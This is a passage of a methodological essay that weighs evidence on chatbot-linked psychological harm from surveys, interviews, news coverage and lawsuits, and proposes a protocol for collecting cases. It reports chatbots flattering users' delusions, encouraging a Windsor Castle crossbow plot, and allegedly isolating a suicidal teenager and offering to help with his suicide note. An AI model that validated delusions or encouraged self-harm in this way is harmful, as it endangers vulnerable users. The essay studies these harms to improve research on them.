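The survey recorded earlier mental illness in 32.4% of all 185 reports, but the second-hand form didn't ask about previous diagnoses, according to a note to the results table. The figure therefore doesn't show that the other two thirds had been well before. If all 60 people with a known history were in the first-hand group, the rate among those asked would be 63%. The real rate may be lower, because some relatives probably volunteered the information.

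Reports that omit an earlier illness could also inflate the number of new illnesses, because a relative's account can then read as if a healthy person suddenly became ill. Clinicians suspected a first presentation of mental illness in 58.9% of second-hand reports and 31.6% of first-hand ones. This matters for deciding whether a chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier.

People's reasons for using the chatbot are also uncertain. The survey lists companionship as the most common, with 37 mentions to 36 for creativity and leisure, and describes this as consistent with the high rate of isolation. But only the first-hand form included a question about what people had used the chatbot for. In those reports, creativity and leisure led companionship by 32 mentions to 30. One or two people answering differently could have reversed either ranking.

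The 49% figure may also understate how often chatbots validated the person's beliefs, because relatives may never have seen the conversation and users may not think to mention that the chatbot agreed. Disagreement is even easier to leave out. Only three of the 185 reports describe a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs, yet in the clinical case of the woman who sought her dead brother, the transcript shows ChatGPT warning her that it could not replace him. A summary of that conversation from memory might well omit the warning.

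No one verified the diagnoses: anyone could tick the boxes for "Psychosis" and "Delusions", and only 55 reports mention a health professional. An American father quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"* said that his wife was using ChatGPT to communicate with spiritual entities. "We don't know that it's psychosis," he said, though he was sure that her behaviour was psychotic. She may have had a delusion, or a new spiritual belief that appalled her husband. A clinician would need to talk to her to find out, and even the clinicians who coded the survey agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions.

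### What interviews add

Interviews at least allow follow-up questions. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, describe interviews with people from an online community for those who have been through a "spiral". The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The published findings cover the first nine participants, and the study had 15 participants by 8 April 2026.

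*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), a summary of the same nine interviews, reports that participants often started with practical tasks and then shifted towards emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Many developed technical projects or sweeping theories with the chatbot, on subjects from quantum physics to cryptography, and its praise sometimes made it seem an "intellectual authority". Several came to believe that it was sentient, and some formed romantic attachments they hadn't been looking for. Some then acted on their beliefs by pursuing patents or contacting outsiders.

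Micky Small, a screenwriter who has told her story publicly, also first used ChatGPT for work. According to *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026), she used it to outline and workshop screenplays during her master's degree, then spent two months in what the article calls an "AI rabbit hole".

By their own account, the Stanford participants were drawn in mostly by recognition. One said the chatbot appealed to a desire for "discovery and visibility and validation", and in another quotation it is described as a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered". This may be why praise for a theory was so effective. It also suggests that loneliness isn't the only vulnerability worth asking about, since someone with a family and a good job can still feel overlooked.

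Participants' later explanations vary. One accused the chatbot of "planting seeds of grandiosity", while another quotation mentions a "midlife crisis". Others were blunter about their own part, with remarks such as "I was just wrong". One intends to keep using chatbots because they make the person so productive. Yang and colleagues list both individual vulnerabilities and the model's behaviour as possible contributing factors, but don't estimate how much each contributed.

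One participant had asked the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. This is a poor way to find out what happened, because the chatbot generates its explanation in the same way as it generated the false claims. Brooks similarly demanded accountability from ChatGPT. He told The Hustle, in *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, that it had "basically" replied that keeping users engaged was its top priority. This reply is not evidence of whether OpenAI designs ChatGPT with that priority. A researcher who hears such an explanation in an interview should ask where it came from.

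### How memories change

People remember a delusion differently once they have stopped believing it. Brooks told Michigan Public that he "fully believed" ChatGPT's story (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). He may well have believed it at times, but the interview doesn't show how often he asked for a reality check and didn't get one.

Support groups can also shape memories. James recognised himself in the newspaper article about Brooks, which gave him a new explanation for what was happening, and he is now a moderator in the group. The explanation may be right, and it seems to have helped him a lot. But his account is no longer independent of Brooks's, so similarities between the two are weaker evidence than if he had given his account before reading the article.

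The group's shared vocabulary makes members' accounts harder to interpret. Harrison Dupré reports that early members compared words that kept turning up in separate conversations, including "recursion", "mirror", "glyph" and "spiral". The group called itself the Spiral. If someone says in an interview that they were caught in a "recursion", the word could come from their chatbot or from other members. A dated chat log could show whether the word appeared before the person joined.

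Members also noticed that many cases began or worsened in late April and early May 2025, soon after ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. In the survey, 86 reports give a date for the start of the harm, and these dates are concentrated between April and September of that year. People who had heard the group's theory might have misremembered when the harm began in a way that fit it, so the survey may not be independent confirmation. Dates tied to a hospital admission or a lost job are less prone to this error.

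The first-hand form may also have encouraged people to describe a sudden change. It included the question "When did you feel the conversation switched?" Some conversations do change abruptly, but someone whose chatbot gradually became more flattering over six months would have to pick a single moment to answer.

### Who comes forward, and why

Brisson received about ten replies to his questionnaires in the first week, and six described deaths or hospitalisations (he told Harrison Dupré it was six out of eight). In the later survey, hospital admissions and suicides together made up less than a quarter of the reports. People with the worst stories were probably the first to answer a stranger's message about AI delusions. The later survey is still selective, because it includes only people who believed that a chatbot had caused harm, found the group and decided to write.

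This process captures some kinds of harm more than others. Eating disorders were the main problem in five of the 38 Danish cases but appear in only two of the survey's 185 reports. Delusions appear in less than a third of the Danish cases but more than half of the survey's reports. A person who uses a chatbot to count calories is unlikely to recognise their experience in stories about sentient machines. The Stanford interviews are even more selective, because participants had to believe they had been in a spiral and be well enough to talk about it for an hour.

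The sources also overlap. Futurism reports that many of the chat logs in the study by Moore and colleagues came from the Human Line Project. Belief in AI sentience was a leading theme in both those logs and the survey, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

Some people have something to gain from how they tell their story. The Human Line Project connects members with lawyers, and it referred Brooks to those who later sued OpenAI for him. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his relative's illness was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of lawsuits by many people over the same product. Brisson is also one of the survey's authors, although the King's College researchers did the coding and analysis without him. (Two of those researchers have funding from OpenAI for other work, so the interests don't all point the same way.)

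Brooks's complaint shows how a lawsuit can influence a user's account. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a "resource tool" for more than two years and then changed without warning, and that he had no previous mental illness. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, lists claims of defective design and failure to warn. A sudden change helps such claims because it suggests that the product caused the harm, and the absence of previous mental illness makes other causes look less likely.

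Both statements could still be true, and other evidence can test them. The chat log shows that the trouble began when Brooks raised a new subject, although the memory update a few weeks earlier may also have contributed. Milton's article adds that he had already been using ChatGPT as a stand-in for a therapist, which is more than a "resource tool". Only medical records could confirm his history.

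People who never sue may also have reasons to play down an earlier illness. One member told Harrison Dupré that those who post about their delusions online get replies such as "You must have had some pre-existing condition." Someone who gets several such replies might leave a past depression out of their account.

Relatives have their own stake in the account. Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that being in a spiral can mean feeling "important, intimately heard", and then wondered whether he had failed to provide that. A husband with that doubt might put too much blame on the chatbot or on himself. His wife would probably describe the same months very differently. People who have recently left a spiral sometimes still speak of their chatbot with reverence.

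### What these accounts are good for

Chat logs record what people typed, which can be a poor guide to how they felt. James said that while he thought he was talking to a "digital god", he got "dopamine from every prompt". His remark isn't evidence about his brain chemistry, but it explains why he kept going better than a count of his messages would. Afterwards, he found conversations with any friction hard, because ChatGPT had offered none. Brisson says his relative now understands that the AI wasn't sentient but still feels an emptiness. If that is common, clinicians shouldn't assume that someone has recovered just because the delusion has gone.

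Accounts are also the best source for much of what happens outside the chat. James spent $900 on a computer setup to free his chatbot, and his friends didn't realise how deeply he had been drawn in. The survey includes 17 people who lost their homes and five who lost custody of their children. A chat log may stop before any of this happens, and a psychiatric note may not mention it. These reports can establish that people attribute such losses to chatbot use. The losses are often easy to verify through bank statements, employers or court records, but the chatbot's role in them is harder to verify.

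Users and relatives can also notice patterns that nobody thought to look for, and several of these patterns would make good hypotheses. Researchers could test members' suspicion of the memory feature by comparing similar conversations with memory on and off. The drift from practical tasks to emotional support should be visible in dated logs. If it is just as common in the logs of people who came to no harm, it is an ordinary way to use a chatbot and a poor warning sign. The participants' wish to be "discovered" would be harder to test, because researchers would need to ask about it before anything went wrong.

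## What can press reports and lawsuits establish?

Suicide appears much more often in press coverage of these cases than in the Human Line Project's survey, where four of 185 reports described one. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyzes 71 news articles about people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide. The difference comes partly from which cases make the news and partly from how the study counts them.

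The researchers searched Google News in a private browser window so their earlier searches wouldn't affect the results. Their main query combined words for chatbots with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization", and they added shorter queries such as "ChatGPT suicide". They screened the first 100 results for each query and kept articles in English or French about a specific case. This gave them 71 articles about 36 cases. Two people coded each article using only what it said, without checking medical records or court documents.

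| Feature of the article | Articles | Published share | Share of all 71 articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports a suicide | 35 of 61 | 57% | 49% |
| Main evidence is chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 | 56% | 48% |
| Main evidence is a police or medical document | 1 of 61 | 2% | 1% |
| Mentions a lawsuit | 42 of 45 | 93% | 59% |
| Includes calls for regulation | 51 of 60 | 85% | 72% |
| Notes an alternative explanation | 4 of 71 | 6% | 6% |

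The published shares mostly leave out articles with no entry for the feature, while the last column counts those articles as lacking it. The difference is largest for lawsuits, where 26 articles have no entry. The coders may have left the field blank when an article didn't mention a lawsuit, in which case the real share is nearer 59% than 93%.

"Chat logs or screenshots" may also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reporter may have seen only a few lines chosen by a family's lawyer. Of the 34 articles in this group, 23 called the chatbot's role "alleged", the usual word for claims in a lawsuit, so many of the excerpts may have come from legal complaints.

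Chung and colleagues coded 61 articles and found their wording fairly cautious. Only five said that the chatbot "caused" the harm, although the researchers had expected many to make stronger causal claims than their evidence supported. But 45 attributed the harm mainly to the AI's behaviour, and hardly any mentioned another possible cause, so readers can come away with only one explanation despite words like "allegedly".

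The articles also said little about people's earlier health. Twelve reported a history of mental illness, four implied one, and eight said there was none. The other 47 gave no usable information, so it would usually be impossible to tell from the articles whether the chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier.

### Counting articles instead of people

The study's percentages describe articles, so a death that many newspapers cover counts many times. Suppose ten articles describe four people. Seven are about a teenager who died, and each of the other three is about a different adult who recovered. Then 70% of the articles report a death, although only one of the four people died. The teenager's age, sex and choice of chatbot also count seven times. If the family released screenshots, at least 70% of the articles will have screenshots as evidence, even if none of the other three conversations has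 been made public.

Chung and colleagues state that their unit of analysis is the article, which is reasonable for a study of news coverage. But in their abstract they wrongly call the 61 coded articles "cases", when there are only 36 cases. They also report there that outcomes were fatal for 90.5% of minors. That percentage comes from 19 of 21 articles about minors, several of which could be about the same child.

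The paper doesn't report how many of the 36 people died by suicide. In their discussion, the authors mention "at least 3 cases" of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had contributed. The true number could be much higher, but the article counts don't show it. The researchers gave each case its own identifier, so they could recount the results by person.

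### The missing earlier coverage

The search was meant to cover everything since November 2022, but it found only articles dated from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026. It missed plenty of earlier coverage. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2023 report about a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, October 2024 reports about a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, and a June 2025 New York Times article about users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling".

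Chung and colleagues' search method is probably a better explanation for their narrow four-month range of dates than the intensified media attention they describe. Google News tends to favour recent articles, so the first 100 results would mostly come from the months just before the search.

The four-month search period could easily have affected the results, because it includes the seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025 but excludes much of the earlier reporting on delusions. A search reaching back to the spring of 2025 might have found proportionally fewer suicides and lawsuits.

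The search terms included ChatGPT and Character AI by name, but not Gemini, Replika or Meta AI, which probably helps explain why 51 of the articles were about ChatGPT and ten about Character.AI. None of the terms referred to divorce, debt or dependence on a chatbot, although the survey of users and families found many harms of this kind.

### Who makes the news

Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives journalists a clear story, identifiable people and documents to quote. Cases without a lawsuit are harder to report. If a man lost his job after months of talking to a chatbot and then deleted his account, a reporter would have little to print besides the man's own version of events.

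Lawyers also select cases, and they have good reason to prefer those with a serious loss, a saved chat log and replies that will shock a jury. Someone who became dependent on a polite chatbot may have been harmed but would make a weak plaintiff. The cases that reach the press through the courts are therefore likely to contain unusually bad replies, and researchers shouldn't use them to judge how chatbots typically respond to people in distress.

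Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 reported a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Selection probably explains much of this difference too, because parents whose child has recovered have strong reasons to keep the story private. The figures therefore don't show that teenagers who get into trouble with a chatbot usually die. The 13-year-old in London with thousands of messages on her phone is known from an anonymous medical case report.

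### Seventy-seven matches, three cases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched two of them for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Many were duplicates, and others were articles about the general problem. Removing both left three individual cases. For 2024, the same filtering reduced eight matches to one.

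The other source, the AI Incident Database, had 12 matches for 2025. Only six were about individual people. Three others described safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite narratives. A language model estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, and its estimates totaled between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that total came from two of the composites. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

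Three cases is almost certainly too few. The AI Incident Database alone had twice as many for the same year, and its collection depends on what the press chose to cover. Removing duplicates can correct overcounting, but cases that never entered the database will still be missing. Mengesha and colleagues treat these counts only as a lower bound when they estimate trends.

### Press cases in research papers

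Early research had to rely on press reports because there was little else. One project appeared in three versions, so their case counts should not be added together. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes about 15 cases. Scientific American gives 17 for an earlier preprint. Sim, in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots*, reports that the final paper in The Lancet Psychiatry analysed 20 media reports, and that no published case reports existed when the work began.

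Morrin and colleagues sensibly use press reports to identify common themes. They also conclude that current evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing schizophrenia in healthy people. That may well be true, but the press cases offer little support for it because they rarely establish whether the person was healthy beforehand. In a later review, Augustin, Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that most reported cases involved no structured psychiatric assessment, and that psychiatric histories often come from the person concerned or from the media.

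Press cases can also look like clinical ones. Jutla and colleagues present five in the format of a medical case series, beginning with "Case 1 – Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two who came to believe in interdimensional guardians. They call these "reported cases", but someone who sees only "Case 1" quoted elsewhere, with several psychiatrists as authors, could easily assume that one of them had examined her.

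Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their 18 cases as documented ones in which a chatbot "demonstrably contributed" to severe psychological harm. But their appendix describes several of these cases with phrases such as "allegedly", "lawsuit argues" and "family claims".

The 18 entries describe at most 13 people. A Florida man appears under both addiction and homicide, and a British man under both homicide and psychosis. None of the three entries on anorexia identifies a person who was harmed. One is about characters on Character.AI, one about a helpline's chatbot that gave bad dietary advice, and one about researchers who posed as teenagers. Three other entries, about teenage boys, seem to come from a single lawsuit against Character.AI and may all describe the same boy. If so, the maximum falls to 11.

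Some of the categories are also odd. None of the three entries under homicide involves a killing by the user. Police shot the Florida man and arrested the British man before he could hurt anyone, and according to the third entry, no homicide had been reported. The only man in the collection who killed someone else is listed under suicide because he then killed himself.

The researchers had GPT-5 turn each entry into 120 invented scenarios, varying the user's age, sex and income. They ran the 2,160 scenarios on four models, which produced 157,054 exchanges. The two men who appear twice account for 480 of the scenarios, or 22%.

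The simulations can still show how a model responds to a disturbing message, even if the original news story was inaccurate. GPT-5, for example, did much better than a model popular for role-play. But simulating more exchanges adds no evidence about the original cases. The press accounts may also have influenced the scores, because the language model that rated each reply had read a description of the scenario, including the harm expected to follow.

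### How one story becomes several confirmations

In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) say their review examines "35 clinical cases", but by the labels in its own table, only about eight are clinical reports or case series about people who may have been harmed. Most of the rest are reviews, opinion pieces and studies of chatbots designed to help. The 35 entries include the whole study by Chung and colleagues, with its 36 media cases (Case 13), the Danish study of 38 patients (Case 11), Østergaard's early warning from 2023 (Case 17) and an experiment from 2005 (Case 34).

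The review's table may also include the same person twice. Case 5 is a 56-year-old man whose persecutory delusions preceded a homicide and suicide. Abesadze and colleagues label the entry a "case-based clinical report", but the man appears to be the former technology executive from Connecticut whose story The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list that executive under suicide. If he is also one of the 36 people in the media study, the table includes him again in Case 13.

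A reader could therefore find him in a newspaper, a simulation study, a media review and a clinical review, and count four sources that agree. They would be independent only if each drew separately on evidence of what happened, such as the chat log, a police file or an interview with the family. If the newspaper's reporter misunderstood a message and the other three sources relied on that article, they would repeat the mistake.

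Details can also change as a story is retold. In Nolan's article, the 35-year-old who died in a confrontation with police had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list bipolar disorder and schizophrenia for what appears to be the same man. The difference could matter to a psychiatrist trying to work out who is vulnerable, and only the man's medical records could settle which diagnoses are correct.

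Morrin and colleagues report the same three themes as Au Yeung and colleagues (spiritual revelation, a godlike AI and romance), but this isn't independent confirmation because Morrin is an author of both papers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August and have spoken publicly about his death. In their complaint, they quote at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. In one reply, ChatGPT contrasted itself with Adam's brother, who it said had met only the side that Adam let him see, and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The parents also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note.

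According to the family's complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

OpenAI replied in November 2025, in court and in a public statement titled *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*. It said the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, which had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them.

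Neither side's numbers mean much without those transcripts. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide prevention line also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may be among the 100 referrals that OpenAI cites in its favour. A referral could also be a single standard sentence in an otherwise harmful reply. Judging either number would require reading the full replies and what Adam had written just before them.

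The quotations are stronger evidence than the counts. OpenAI has the complete log, and it publicly objected to the choice of passages. If the family had misquoted them, the company would have had good reason to say so. It is therefore reasonable to accept that ChatGPT produced those words, and some of them are alarming in almost any context. We can't tell from the excerpts how typical they were, or whether ChatGPT became more or less cautious over the months. The missing context could also be worse for OpenAI than the excerpts are.

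The private messages of a boy who has died are sealed for good reasons, but this means researchers see only excerpts. Neither the family's lawyer nor OpenAI has a reason to quote ChatGPT replies that weaken their own case, so researchers should count a feature missing from the excerpts as unknown, not absent.

Court decisions may not establish what happened. When a US judge decides early on whether a case can go ahead, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so a headline saying that a lawsuit can proceed doesn't mean the claims have been proven. Many lawsuits end in a settlement, which usually leaves the facts undecided. Mengesha and colleagues cite a January 2026 CNN report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including suicides.

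### The state lawsuits

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. This reply covers its current safeguards and plans, but not the claims about what ChatGPT told particular users.

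Unlike the Raines, the states in these lawsuits may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers can focus on what the company knew and what it told the public. A win for the states would therefore not establish that ChatGPT caused the harm in the individual cases they mention.

The eight new state lawsuits may repeat cases of harm that were already known. OpenAI already faced more than a dozen private suits, and a state can use the same families' stories as examples. The states could still add a lot of evidence if they obtain internal documents, such as safety tests or records of how often the company's systems flagged conversations. Families can seek these documents too, but they start with little more than what is on the user's phone or computer.

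### When press evidence is strong

Press evidence is strongest when reporters have the whole conversation, because they can then check whether a shocking reply was typical, what the user had asked for, and whether the chatbot had given better advice earlier. The evidence in the Brooks case is unusually strong because a named expert, Adler, read the full log.

Most expert comments in the press are weaker evidence than that. Experts appear in 48 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues coded, often alongside legal advocates. A psychiatrist who has only heard a reporter's summary can explain psychosis in general but can't confirm what happened in the conversation. Articles should say how much of the chat log the expert read.

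Evidence of the events from outside the chat also helps. The British man in the collection by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues broke into Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence. The court saw his messages with a Replika chatbot, which had told him "We have to find a way" when they discussed the plan. The break-in, his intention and the chatbot's encouragement are all well supported. But to decide his guilt and sentence, the court didn't need to work out whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

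Sometimes a chatbot's messages explain a specific action better than they explain an illness. A 76-year-old American with cognitive impairment believed that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. Reuters reported that the chatbot had invited him to New York. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and later died of his injuries. A transcript can establish the invitation, which explains the journey much more directly than a few flattering replies would explain a psychosis that developed over months.

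## How should researchers collect cases?

Researchers have no agreed procedure for collecting cases of chatbot harm. The procedure below draws on the studies already described and on two established medical methods, the CARE guidelines for case reports and psychological autopsy (a way of investigating suicides). Steps with no named source are proposals that still need testing.

### What counts as a case

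A collection needs a definition that different researchers would apply in the same way. The proposed one counts a person as a case if:

1. There is evidence that they used a particular chatbot, with at least approximate dates.
2. They suffered a specific harm that someone else could in principle check, such as a hospital admission, a lost job or a suicide attempt. A delusion counts if the report describes the belief and what the person did because of it.
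3. The person, or someone who knows or treated them, has stated how the conversations relate to the harm.

The third condition doesn't require the statement to be true. It is there because otherwise anyone who uses ChatGPT and becomes depressed would qualify.

Each case then gets a grade for its evidence.

| Grade | What the researchers have | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The full chat log, plus evidence from outside the chat that the harm happened | An export of all the user's conversations and a hospital discharge letter (invented) |
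| B | Part of the log, or a full log with nothing to corroborate the harm | The patient in Shah and Morrin's report, whose transcript starts after he took the drugs |
| C | An account from the person, a relative or a clinician, without a log | The reports in the Human Line Project's survey |
| D | Press reports or legal complaints only | The 36 cases in Chung and colleagues' news search |

The grade depends on what evidence a research team has, so the same case can get different grades in different collections. Allan Brooks's case would get a D from a team that has only read about him in Toronto Life, but could get an A from a team that has his chat log and medical records. A high grade doesn't mean that the harm was severe or that the chatbot caused it.

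The definition is hard to apply to cases like this invented one. A 44-year-old delivery driver spends four months asking a chatbot about his family tree. He concludes that he is heir to a foreign title, resigns from his job and borrows €8,000 to pay lawyers. His wife blames the chatbot and sends researchers 30 screenshots in which it calls his evidence compelling. He says he had wanted to leave the job for years. He has deleted the conversations and hasn't seen a doctor.

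He counts as a case, with grade B, because the screenshots document his chatbot use, the debt and resignation are specific, and his wife links them to the chatbot. Researchers should record his denial alongside her claim. They should also record the debt and the lost job but leave open whether he has a delusion, because someone who believes a chatbot's confident claims about his ancestors may simply be mistaken. If he had kept his job and spent nothing, he wouldn't be a case, however strange his belief.

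The definition leaves out people whose chatbot use nobody thought to connect with their illness. Researchers who come across such people should record them on a separate list. Otherwise the collection will contain only cases in which someone already suspected a link to the chatbot.

### Where to find cases

| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support groups | People who already blame a chatbot, and relatives of people who don't | People who recover alone, or whose harm doesn't resemble the group's stories |
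| Journalists' referrals | People with dramatic stories, saved logs and a willingness to talk | People with quieter harms or a strong wish for privacy |
| Clinics | People ill enough to need treatment, usually with a diagnosis and a history | People who recover at home or never mention the chatbot |
| Open surveys | People outside any group or clinic | People who never see the invitation or are too ill to answer it |
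| Companies' own data | Every user of the product, including those who never report anything | Whatever happened outside the chat or on another company's chatbot |

Researchers should look for cases in at least two places that are likely to miss different cases, such as a support group and a clinic, because no single source is good enough alone. They should also record how they found each person.

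Moore and colleagues used three of these routes to obtain their 19 logs. From September 2025 to January 2026 they ran an online survey in which people could describe their experience and upload their conversations. They advertised it on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project shared more logs with its members' consent, after removing identifying details. Journalists also referred people whose stories they had already investigated.

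The recruitment page of SPIRALS, the Stanford project that published the study, opens with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is a reasonable way to find cases, but it attracts people who have already made up their minds about the chatbot. Every survey question was optional, which may have encouraged nervous people to take part, but it also meant that only four or five of the 19 participants gave their age and gender (four according to the paper's text, five according to its table).

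Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs because they weren't in English. They also excluded files that were hard to process, such as images, and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Leaving out images probably removed people who had only screenshots, perhaps because they had lost access to their accounts. A larger project could convert images to text and hire raters who read other languages. Any project should publish the number of logs it excluded for each reason. The Stanford paper gives this number only for language.

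### What to record

The CARE guidelines are a checklist for doctors who write up individual patients. Twenty-seven people with experience of writing or editing case reports helped develop its 13 items (Rison, Kidd and Koch, 2013, *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports*). These include a timeline, follow-up and outcomes, the patient's perspective and informed consent. The checklist (CARE, 2013) includes outcomes assessed by both the clinician and the patient. Recording both assessments is useful here because a doctor may consider a patient recovered when the patient still misses the chatbot every day.

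CARE has no items specific to chatbots, and the forms researchers have used so far leave a lot out. The Human Line Project's form for relatives has a question about which platform the person used, but none about the model, sleep or drugs. The question "What is your gender?" appears among questions about the affected person, so some relatives may have given their own gender. Only 64 of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* included how long the person had used the chatbot.

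The following minimum record is a proposal based on the gaps in earlier studies.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | First use, first unusual belief, first harm, last use | A chatbot can't have contributed to something that came before it |
| Model and version | Product, model name and any change of model | Versions from the same company can behave very differently |
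| Memory settings | Whether memory was on, what it had saved, any custom instructions | A new chat may not have been a fresh start |
| Hours of use | Hours per day at the start and at the peak, and how many were at night | Heavy use can be a cause or a symptom |
| Earlier history | Diagnoses, treatment, family history | Separates new illness from existing illness |
| Sleep and substances | Sleep in the weeks before the harm, drugs, alcohol, changes in medication | Either can trigger psychosis or mania without a chatbot |
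| Other stressors | Bereavement, debt, separation, trouble at work | Possible alternative explanations |
| First unusual belief | The message where it first appears, and whether the user or the chatbot raised it | Shows whether the chatbot introduced the idea or took it up |
| Attempts to stop | Who tried, how, and how the chatbot responded | Shows whether there were chances to end the spiral |
| Outcome | Harm, treatment, present condition and the date of the last check | People can relapse after a report ends |
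| Benefits | What the person valued about the conversations | Helps explain why they continued |

Each entry should name its source, because "slept three hours a night" is stronger evidence when it comes from message times than from memory. It should also show whether the answer to a question was "no" or nobody asked. The clinicians who coded the Human Line survey made a similar distinction, rating features as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent.

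Sometimes the user and the chatbot both contribute to the first unusual belief. Brooks, for example, had the idea about four dimensions, and ChatGPT turned it into a named theory. In such cases, researchers should record both the user's message and the chatbot's.

### Investigating a death

When someone has died, other people have to supply much of this record. In a psychological autopsy, researchers interview the person's relatives and friends, using both open questions and standard diagnostic interviews, and read the medical records. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* (Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to all 120 suicides by Inuit in that Canadian territory from 2003 to 2006. The researchers carried out 279 interviews, an average of 2.3 for each person who had died.

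One recommended approach is to interview people who knew the user in different ways. Parents usually know most about childhood, while a sibling or friend may know about drug use that the parents never noticed. The same is probably true of a teenager's second chatbot account, which a sibling or friend may know about when the parents don't.

Informants often contradict each other, as *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* points out. In *Completed Suicide With Violent and Non-violent Methods by the Elderly*, a study in rural China, researchers interviewed two informants at the same time in different places so that neither could influence the other. Chatbot researchers could do the same, and ask about the chatbot only after the informants have given their own explanation of the death.

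Psychological autopsies seem reliable for psychiatric diagnoses. Chachamovich and colleagues cite a study of 131 people in which diagnoses made this way closely matched those clinicians had made before the death (a kappa of 0.84 for the main psychiatric disorders, where 1 is perfect agreement). But relatives who can recognise depression may know nothing about a chatbot conversation on a locked phone, so interviews can't replace the chat log.

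Researchers may also examine any letters the person left, as in *The role of informal caregivers in suicide prevention for men*. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT offered to help him write a suicide note. Researchers should therefore check any letter against the chat log, if there is one, before treating every word as the person's own.

The Nunavut team waited at least a year before approaching families, to avoid the first period of grief, while the team in rural China waited two to six months. Chat logs may be lost in that time, so a sensible compromise would be to help the family save the log early, store it unread, and hold the interviews later.

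### Getting the whole log

The best source is the official export, a file that the user requests from the company. ChatGPT's export is a structured text file (JSON) that includes the time of each message and the model that answered. Ten of the 19 Stanford participants sent JSON files, six sent PDFs, two sent Word documents and one sent a web page. The PDFs don't contain message times, and the model is unknown only for the eight participants who sent PDFs or Word documents.

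A researcher can guide the participant through the export on a video call and ask them to send the file unopened. The researcher should also ask for saved memories and custom instructions, and whether the person used other accounts or other companies' chatbots. Brooks's ChatGPT log, for example, wouldn't include the Gemini chat that helped end his belief, except for what he pasted into ChatGPT.

Even an official export needs interpretation. Moore and colleagues explain that ChatGPT saves a conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user asks for a new reply or edits an earlier message. To get one continuous conversation, they followed the branch marked as current in the file or, if none was marked, the longest one. They also dropped messages that ChatGPT hides from the user, although these can influence its replies.

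The discarded branches may contain important evidence. Suppose a user asks whether a theory is sound, gets four cautious replies, requests a new one each time, and stops at the fifth, which calls the theory brilliant. The single-branch log contains only the praise, so the chatbot looks consistently sycophantic even though the user rejected four better answers. Researchers should keep the original file and count how often the user asked for another reply.

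An export is ordinary text that anyone can change, so it needs checking for gaps and edits:

- In a ChatGPT export, each message points to the one before it. A broken link suggests that someone has removed a message.
- A week without messages from someone who normally writes every night is worth asking about.
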